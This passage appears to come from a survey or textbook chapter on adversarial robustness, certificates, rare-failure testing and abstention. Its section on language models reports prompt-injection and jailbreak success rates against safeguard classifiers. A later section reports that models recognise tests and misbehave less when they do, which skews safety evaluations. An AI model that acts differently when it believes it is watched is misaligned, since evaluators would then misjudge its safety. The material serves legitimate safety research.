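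Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a short example, adapted from earlier work by Meunier and colleagues, in which consistency fails for adversarial risk. Suppose both labels are equally likely for every input, and the adversary can turn any input into any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an adversarial error rate of 50%, the lowest possible. Now take a classifier with a score of 0.01 at one input and −0.01 everywhere else. The adversary can always find a wrong answer, so the error rate is 100%. But its worst-case logistic loss is only

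$$\phi(-0.01) \approx 0.698,$$

while the minimum is $\phi(0) \approx 0.693$. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the loss as close to the minimum as we like, and the error rate stays at 100%.

The cause is that a convex loss favours scores near zero when the two labels are equally likely, and an adversary can easily reverse such scores. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a surrogate is consistent for adversarial risk, whatever the data distribution, exactly when

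$$\min_{\alpha}\; \tfrac12\phi(\alpha) + \tfrac12\phi(-\alpha) \;<\; \phi(0).$$

Strictly, the left side is the greatest lower bound, which a loss need not reach. No convex loss satisfies this condition, but the ramp loss does. The ramp loss is 1 for negative $\alpha$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $\alpha = \rho$ and stays there. At $\alpha = \rho$ the left side is ½, and the right side is 1. The ramp loss is therefore lower for a definite answer even when the labels are evenly split, but it is harder to minimise.

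The problem also affects simple models. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers and calibration, a version of consistency that considers one input at a time. They proved that no convex loss is calibrated for adversarial error in general. In their illustration, 10.4% of cases lay close enough to the boundary for an adversary to exploit after training with a convex loss, compared with 1.2% with a ramp loss. Bao and colleagues later rewrote the paper because its definition of calibration was wrong. They withdrew a claim that calibration always implies consistency, but the main results still held.

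These failures may be rare in practice. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls the counterexample fairly atypical. When inputs have a probability density, a convex loss fails only if there are essentially different classifiers that all minimise the adversarial error. Frank also bounds the damage when labels remain fairly clear under the optimal attack. If the likelier label then always has a probability of at least 90%, the formula for the logistic loss is

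$$\text{excess adversarial error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{excess adversarial loss}}{0.693 - 0.325}.$$

If the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate is therefore within 2.7 percentage points of its own minimum. For photographs with clear labels, the choice of a convex loss is unlikely to explain most of the remaining errors. It is more likely to matter for scans where the evidence is evenly balanced.

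### Certificates from random noise

A classifier with low error under every known attack may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter the classifier's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to obtain certificates by turning any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds independent normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number in each copy, and returns the original classifier's most common answer across the copies.

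If the commonest answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer has a probability of at most $p_B$, the smoothed answer cannot change within a distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 \approx 0.64$.

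To see why for two labels, suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "healthy". Of all classifiers with this property, the one most vulnerable to a change $\delta$ has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Moving the input by $\delta$ reduces its share of "healthy" labels from 90% to $\Phi(1.28 - \|\delta\|/0.5)$. This share reaches 50% when $\delta$ has length 0.64, so no shorter change can alter the majority label of any classifier that starts at 90%. Guaranteeing a larger distance would require knowing more about the classifier, because a change of length 0.64 is enough to remove the majority when the boundary is flat. For the linear example above, smoothing certifies the exact safe distance of 0.179.

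The user can only estimate $p_A$ from a sample, which limits the radius they can certify. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 99.3%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this certifies a radius of about 1.23, even if the classifier is more robust than that. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy counts only answers that are both correct and certified.

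| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy, unaltered | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 71% at a radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

These certificates cover smaller changes than they may appear to. A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 8/255 in about 1,000 numbers, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Changing all of them by 4/255, as the ImageNet leaderboard permits, produces a change of total length about 6.1. A certificate guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, so a certified answer can be wrong.

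### Prediction sets under attack

An attack also breaks the guarantee of conformal prediction, because altered inputs are not exchangeable with the unaltered calibration cases. Gendler and colleagues restored it in 2022 by smoothing the nonconformity scores. Let $\bar s(x,y)$ be the average score over copies of $x$ with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, where scores lie between 0 and 1, and let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function. If an adversary moves $x$ by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, then $\Phi^{-1}(\bar s)$ changes by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Raising the threshold by $\varepsilon/\sigma$ on this scale therefore keeps every true label that the prediction set would have contained without the attack.

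Suppose the scan's scores of 0.40 for "healthy", 0.70 for "pneumonia" and 0.90 for "lung cancer" are averages over noisy copies. The ordinary threshold of 0.85 excludes "lung cancer". If $\varepsilon = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the threshold rises from $\Phi^{-1}(0.85) = 1.04$ to 1.54, which corresponds to a score of 0.94. The set now contains all three labels and gives the doctor no information. Every patient gets the more cautious set, whether or not anyone has altered their scan. An attacker can make the sets even larger by lowering the scores of wrong labels, since the guarantee concerns only coverage.

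Yan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the original proof required exact averages, which no program can compute. When they allowed for sampling error, the corrected method's prediction sets often included every label. They transformed the scores and changed the training, which reduced the size of the sets by factors of up to 4.4 on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 on ImageNet. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* uses tighter bounds on the scores and also covers attacks on the calibration data. In 2025 Zargarbashi and Bojchevski cut the number of noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image from about 10,000 to 150 and produced smaller sets than earlier methods.

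### When a change alters the true label

The definition of adversarial risk assumes that permitted changes do not alter the true label. Suppose a hospital treats lung nodules of at least 6 mm and an adversary can change a nodule's apparent diameter by up to 0.5 mm. If 8% of nodules measure between 5.5 and 6.5 mm, a program that applies the rule perfectly has an adversarial risk of 8%, because the adversary can move the apparent diameter of each of these nodules across the 6 mm threshold.

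*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contrasts this "constant-in-the-ball" risk with "exact-in-the-ball" risk, which compares the answer with the true label of the altered input. Under the second definition, the perfect program has no adversarial risk. The right choice depends on what the label describes. If it describes the size of a patient's nodule, editing the image file doesn't change that size, so the first definition correctly counts an error. If it describes the picture itself, such as "horse", and the change turns the picture into one of a dog, then "dog" is the correct answer. But the second definition requires true labels for inputs that nobody has labelled, so benchmarks use the first.

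Some attacked images no longer fit their original labels, which affects the CIFAR-10 results. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network that leads the leaderboard, then examined the 2,629 attacked test images that it got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. The researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people had given the same answer, which differed from the original label.

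The people recognised about 64% of the 2,629 images on average. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human estimate rises partly because the researchers used the participants' answers to decide which images were valid. The sample was also very small, with only three team members. The study is good evidence that some of the benchmark's "errors" are reasonable answers, but the share is uncertain.

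Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far more data and larger networks could reduce the remaining error. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The constants $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters.

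The formula showed that the previous best network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of that size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, was about one percentage point more accurate under attack. Extrapolated to perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching the estimated human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. A prediction so far beyond the data could easily be wrong, and it applies to one family of networks and one kind of training. Still, it suggests that greater scale alone is an impractical solution. The predicted limit is close to the estimated human accuracy, but that estimate comes from so few participants that the match may be a coincidence.

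### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most papers on defences had studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They argued that real attackers rarely need to start from a given image and change it in a way nobody can notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will accept a cropped picture or a film of a television screen, so the attacker only has to preserve the content. In other cases, the input only has to look unsuspicious, or there is no restriction on it at all.

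Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers use a fixed method that does not depend on the classifier, their inputs form an ordinary distribution, and the defender can collect examples and train on them. The defender's task is much harder when attackers can study the finished classifier and respond to it, as the spammer does with the filter.

One reply is that small changes are a minimum test. An attacker with more options can still make the small changes, so the adversarial risk is at least as high for a larger set of changes. This reply is valid, but passing the test does not establish robustness to other changes. A network that resists changes of 8/255 may still fail on a cropped picture. The maintainers of RobustBench reply instead that robust networks are useful for other purposes, such as learning new tasks and making classifiers easier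 to interpret. Gilmer and colleagues had explicitly exempted research with such aims.

The objection is therefore right that high accuracy on these benchmarks does not make a product secure. In the hospital's case, someone who wants to commit insurance fraud could submit another patient's scan, and no limit on pixel changes would prevent that. The benchmarks are still useful as a clear mathematical problem on which researchers can measure progress, and results since 2018 show that even this limited problem is hard.

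### Defending language models

Text inputs to language models have no natural equivalent of a small pixel change. A user can type anything, and a web page that the model reads may contain hidden instructions. Because the attacker has few restrictions, the defences lack certificates like those for images, and the evidence for these defences comes from experiments.

Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that adversarial training of Gemini 2.5 on examples of hidden instructions made such attacks succeed less often without a noticeable loss of general ability, but did not stop them all. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded when it used a web browser with additional safeguards, and described this as still a meaningful risk. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding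 at least once.

A second defence uses separate classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained them in 2025 on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. On 10,000 synthetic attempts to obtain forbidden information, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased computation by 23.7%. In a public challenge shortly afterwards, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them using a single method for all eight.

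A new version, published in January 2026, examines each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more. Anthropic reported that this used one-fortieth as much compute as running the second classifier on every exchange, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic also reported strong protection in 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system.

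These are developers' tests of their own systems. Adversarial risk depends on the best attack for each request, so a success rate averaged over a list of attacks can greatly understate it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, attack success rates in the original evaluations had been near zero.

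## Searching for failures before deployment

Before people rely on a system, its developers can test it on randomly chosen cases and count the failures. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which falls to 5% when $pn = 3$. If a system passes 3,000 random trials without a failure, its developers can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below $3/3{,}000 = 0.1\%$. A rate just under this limit would still produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

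Much lower limits can be too expensive to establish. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the same formula, the company would need about 300 million test miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying.

Adversarial testing means searching for inputs on which a system fails, and it usually finds failures in far fewer trials than random testing. But a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless it would have found any that existed. The share of tests the system fails also doesn't estimate its failure rate in use, because the tester has picked hard cases.

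### What an unsuccessful search proves

Because a search may miss the worst permitted change to an input, it gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the shortfall the model's obscurity to that search:

$$\text{obscurity} = R^{\varepsilon}_P(f) - \hat R_a(f)$$

Here $\hat R_a(f)$ is the error rate on the altered inputs that the search $a$ produces. A larger test set does not remove this bias, because the search can still miss the worst alteration of each input.

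In the two-scanner hospital, the error rate rises from 7.5% to 18.5% when an adversary can alter every scan. Suppose a weak search finds only half of the additional errors, giving a measured rate of 13%. The hospital then trains its classifier against that search, and the measured rate falls to 9%. The hospital cannot tell from this measurement whether the training removed failures or made them harder for this search to find while the true rate stayed at 18.5%.

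Most searches on images can miss failures because they follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the loss is flat close to each image, or if the defence includes a step with no gradient, the search has no direction to follow, even though damaging changes still exist a little further away. Earlier research had shown that training against a one-step search can produce a network like this.

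Uesato and colleagues tested five defences with stronger searches. They estimated the gradient, where it was missing or useless, by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby images. They attacked the classifier together with the step that cleaned up its input, where earlier tests had attacked only the classifier. Each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, stronger search |
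|---|---|---|---|
| Moving images towards the training distribution | CIFAR-10 | 75% | Below 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | Below 1% |
| A network that removes the alteration | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | No reduction |

The network that removes alterations had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks, but none of the attackers knew which defence they faced, so the number of attacks was a poor measure of how strong the test was. Adversarial training was the exception, as the search without gradients did slightly worse against it than the ordinary search did. On only 0.2% of images did the search without gradients succeed where the ordinary search had failed.

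Uesato and colleagues also examined a detector that flagged an image as altered if a generative model gave it a low density. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.7% of altered images. When they searched for images that were both misclassified and high in density, it caught none.

Such failures were common. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed the same for most of the language-model defences they attacked.

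A tester can check a search by running it on a system with known failures, but success there does not prove that the search will work elsewhere. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports attacks on six defended agents trained by trial and error. The researchers attacked each agent with 432 versions of the same search, which differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another. For a fair test, the tester therefore has to tune the search to each system.

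### Learning where failures occur

Rare failures make it hard to learn where to search. One agent that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested failed only once in 110,000 episodes after training for about 300,000. Training a program to predict that agent's failures from its own record would have taken far more episodes than training the agent did.

Their solution was to learn from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. These had failed much more often, and the training records already contained those failures. The method has four steps.

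1. Record the starting conditions and the outcome of each training episode, together with the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.
2. Train a predictor $g(x)$ of the probability that the agent fails from the starting condition $x$.
3. To find a failure, draw 1,000 or more starting conditions at random, run the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeat until it fails.
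4. To estimate the failure rate, choose the tests at random but favour the risky ones, then correct for this choice with weights.

The weights in step 4 are density ratios, with the tests as the source and deployment as the target. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of a starting condition in deployment and $T(x)$ its probability in the tests, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Q(x_i)}{T(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

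where $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. This technique is called importance sampling. The estimate is right on average for any choice of $T$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. If $g$ is accurate, the estimate varies least when $T(x)$ is proportional to $Q(x)\sqrt{g(x)}$.

Suppose 1% of roads are twisty, and a car crashes on 10% of its trips along them but on only one trip in 100,000 along other roads. Its overall crash rate is about 0.1%. The formula puts half of the tests on twisty roads. In 1,000 tests, the car crashes about 50 times on those roads. Weighting each crash by $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ gives an estimated overall crash rate of $50 \times 0.02/1{,}000 = 0.1\%$. Random testing would need about 26 times as many tests for the same precision.

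The square root matters because if the tester chose roads in proportion to $g$ itself, 99% of the tests would be on twisty roads. A crash on an ordinary road would then be very rare but would count about 100 times, so the estimate would be no more precise than one from random testing.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, with five agents for each. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly shaped tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it kept a human-like body standing from a random starting pose and failed if the body fell. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, and the number needed for a 95% chance of estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three.

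| Task and method | To find a failure | To estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, random tests | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Driving, with the predictor | 5 | 750 |
| Standing, random tests | 110,000 | 510,000 |
| Standing, with the predictor | 33 | 15,000 |

The median saving in finding a failure was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for standing. The savings in estimating the failure rate were smaller, at 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first. Measured in hours, the saving for standing was 61-fold, because training the predictor took 70 minutes.

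A simpler search, which repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, worked less well. It needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median standing agent, and it found none for one of the five. That agent had apparently learned to handle those starting poses but was still unsafe in others.

The predictor also helped to choose between versions of an agent. Of 50 versions saved during training, 36 never failed in the random tests, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among the 36. The predictor led to a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability went up and down during training, so choosing the latest version would not have been a good substitute.

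The method relies on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. Only the relative sizes of the predicted probabilities matter, since doubling all of them would change neither the search nor the estimate. But if $g$ is close to zero for failures that only the final agent has, the tests will rarely include them and the estimate will usually be too low. Running random tests alongside limits the loss of efficiency to a factor of two, but these are unlikely to reveal a failure that is both new and rare.

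The estimate also holds only for the assumed distribution $Q$. If twisty roads became more common, the tester could reweight the same 50 crashes. But reweighting cannot correct for a kind of road that the tests left out, as with scanner C.

### Paying people to find failures

Programs often cannot tell whether a text model has failed a test, so people have to search for failures. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, chose a task where failures are easy to recognise. A language model continued short excerpts from stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier failed if it accepted such a continuation.

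The researchers improved the classifier in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier wrongly accepted. In the second, another language model paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. All the classifiers trained on the same total number of passages, so the later ones had no advantage from extra data.

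The contractors' average time to find a failure roughly doubled, which is the main evidence that the classifier improved.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After the three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Random testing could not detect this improvement. Of about 100,000 new passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and each of the four classifiers missed two or three of those. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with any true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so the test could not have distinguished a classifier from one ten times as reliable.

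The low miss rate came largely from a cautious threshold. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, which did little damage because the story generator could produce another. A hospital could not discard a quarter of its healthy patients' scans in the same way.

Time to failure is an imperfect measure because it depends on who is searching and what they count as a failure. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases against the final classifier, but Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves. If one person can still find a failure in 26 minutes, the system is far less reliable than a dangerous application would require.

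### Attempts to make Go programs robust

The board game Go is a favourable setting for robustness because the rules limit what an opponent can do, a program can determine who has won, and the best programs play far better than any human. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found ways to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

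"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary trained in games against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network but could not see its weights. Its first successful strategy tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

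When Wang and colleagues blocked that trick, a new search found another. The adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring after KataGo failed to detect the danger. This strategy won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateurs could beat the adversary, but human experts could learn its strategy and use it to defeat KataGo.

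KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training games probably included few positions of this kind. The adversary changed the distribution of positions, so KataGo's excellent average record no longer predicted how well it would play.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, which added hand-made ring positions to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary found a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a Go program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness.

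| Defence | Program's search steps per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The results for the nine rounds show that an old search can be misleading. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on. The new adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the program's training computation, and the one that won 42% at the highest setting used 26%. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People found these no harder to defend against, but the programs had evidently not learned the general idea.

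The defences did have some effect. The adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 search steps, whereas the original ring attack had won 97% against an undefended program at that setting. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. The bottleneck is finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in their nine rounds.

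### Estimating failures that no test has found

Importance sampling still requires the tests to find some failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) also tries methods that don't need any. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, which proposed mechanistic anomaly detection.

Wu and Hilton used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of program code. For each, they asked how often the model would output a particular next token, which is a word or part of a word. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, random testing would produce the most common of these tokens 0.7 times on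 average and the rarest 0.00007 times.

Two of the methods used importance sampling and relied on gradients to find inputs that made the token more likely. The other two extrapolated from ordinary inputs. The more sophisticated of these split the model's internal activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counted how many would produce the token.

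To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This asymmetry suits safety testing, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake. Importance sampling generally did best, and both approaches did better than random testing.

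Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it could work even when no search can find a failure. Developers might then train a model to reduce the estimated probability, and so remove failures that nobody has seen. But the method treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this error mainly causes overestimates for rare events. Importance sampling underestimates the probability of the rarest outputs, because it often finds no example and gives an estimate of zero.

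Testers can also split a rare event into stages that are each common enough to measure. For example, if an output's score must pass nine levels, and one in ten cases that reach a level passes the next, the overall probability is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. This method requires a score that shows how close a case came to failing, which the driving and standing tests did not provide.

Jones and colleagues studied broader kinds of behaviour in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They used the fact that a language model gives a probability to every possible answer, so a tester can measure how likely a bad answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. They measured this probability for a modest number of prompts, tracked how the highest values grew with the number of prompts, and extended the trend to the much larger number expected in deployment.

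Suppose the highest probability of a bad answer to any one prompt is $10^{-6}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. In the type of trend Jones and colleagues used, the exponent is multiplied by the same factor, here two thirds, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast for a million prompts is an exponent of about −1.2, or a 6.5% chance of a bad answer to the worst prompt, although none of the 1,000 tested had a chance above one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

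These methods have limited scope. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens and artificial inputs. A forecast from a small sample depends on the trend continuing and on deployment prompts coming from the same distribution as the sample. If users find a new kind of request, or an attacker searches for one, the highest probability may be far above the forecast.

### When a model can recognise a test

Every method described so far assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in real use. Language models may not, because test inputs often contain signs that they are tests, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. When this ability affects the model's behaviour, moving from testing to deployment is itself a harmful distribution change.

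Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. It recognises 99% of tests and never mistakes real use for a test. The expected failure rate in testing is 0.01%, so there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will reveal no failures. If they reveal none, the usual calculation would put the failure rate below 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses, but the model would in fact fail about 10,000 times. A harmless habit of being more careful with tidy, exam-like prompts would bias the result in the same way as a plan to deceive.

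Models can already recognise many tests. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that the best model they examined distinguished tests from real conversations with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, judged from the model's written reasoning, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They also found that models misbehaved less when they were aware of being tested, so they could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the success of a training method meant to prevent covert misbehaviour.

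Written reasoning is an imperfect measure of evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention the possibility without acting differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examined what the internal activations of six open-weight models represented, what the models wrote, and whether awareness changed their behaviour. It concluded that no single metric captures evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a newer benchmark for measuring it in frontier models. Two other papers from 2026, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, have titles that suggest researchers still dispute how much awareness affects behaviour.

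Deceiving a final check may be difficult. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a system may know little about the tests and cannot practise against them, though one with long-term aims might still have a reason to try. Developers can also weaken a final check by using it repeatedly. If they adjust a model until it passes, they are in effect training against the test, and may select a version that recognises the test instead of one that is safe.

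More realistic tests, such as ones built from real conversations, would help. The two-sample methods for detecting distribution change offer a partial check of how realistic the tests are. If a simple classifier can separate the test prompts from real ones, a capable model probably can too. The check is only partial because a more capable model may detect differences that the classifier misses.

A search for rare failures tends to produce strange inputs, which are easier to recognise as tests. Restricting the search to realistic inputs reduces this problem but may miss the failures that strange inputs would cause in deployment.

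## Abstaining and asking for help on unfamiliar inputs

Testing will not reveal every failure before deployment, but a system can avoid some of the remaining mistakes by declining to answer. A predictor that can do this is called a selective predictor. Its performance is measured by its error rate on the cases it answers and its abstention rate, which is the share of cases it leaves unanswered. Both measures are needed because a predictor can avoid all errors by never answering, or reach an abstention rate of zero by always answering.

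Both numbers depend on the distribution. Suppose the hospital's classifier answers only for scans from scanner A. On the source distribution, it abstains on 10% of scans, and its error rate on the rest is 5%, down from 7.5% when it answered for every scan. When scanner B's share rises to 80%, the error rate on answered scans is still 5%, but the classifier abstains on 80% of scans.

The usual selective predictor abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains that many of the scores used for this come from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as an abstention, the predictor should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%. But its estimate of that chance must be accurate on the target distribution, and a classifier can be confidently wrong after the distribution changes. Another approach ignores confidence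 and answers only when the training data determine the answer.

### Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

Suppose the inputs are numbers, labelled 0 below an unknown threshold and 1 at or above it. In the training data, the largest input labelled 0 is 0.4 and the smallest labelled 1 is 0.6, so the threshold lies between them. Every threshold that fits the data gives the same answers outside this gap, so the learner answers there and abstains inside it. If it later learns that 0.5 is labelled 1, the gap shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.5.

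If the true rule is a threshold, this learner never makes a mistake on any target distribution. But if a learner must always answer, an adversary can keep choosing inputs in the gap, and whatever the learner answers, some threshold still consistent with the data makes that answer wrong.

Li, Littman and Walsh introduced this approach in 2008 as "knows what it knows" learning, the technique in Mallah's survey. The learner may answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, but all its other answers must be accurate. If it starts with 1,000 possible rules, the true label it receives after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one of them, so it abstains at most 999 times. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most nine mistakes. Avoiding mistakes entirely can therefore require many abstentions, and with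 infinitely many possible thresholds an adversary can make the abstaining learner abstain for ever.

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016), partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, applies the same principle to turning questions about American geography into database queries. The training data doesn't show which word produces which part of a query. But given the correct queries for "area of Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "cities in Iowa", the program can add the first two and subtract the third to get the query for "area of Ohio". Every way of mapping words to query parts that fits the training data must give this result. The program doesn't need to check every mapping, because in a relaxed version of the problem, if two suitably random mappings agree on a question, then with probability 1 they all do.

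The program was trained on 600 questions and tested on 280 new ones. It translated 59% of the new questions completely and made no mistakes, while the best existing system had 91.1% precision and recall. With only about 165 answers to judge from, the program's true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The theoretical guarantee did not apply because real questions did not fit the program's assumptions exactly.

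Suppose the label in the threshold example is also 1 below 0.05, where there are no training cases. Every threshold gives 0 there, so the unanimous answer is wrong. Considering more rules reduces this risk but causes more abstentions. If the label could be 1 inside any interval and all the training labels are 0, a tiny interval could lie between any two training cases, so the learner has to abstain on nearly every new input. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, point out that most families of rules that people care about have this problem.

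### Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs

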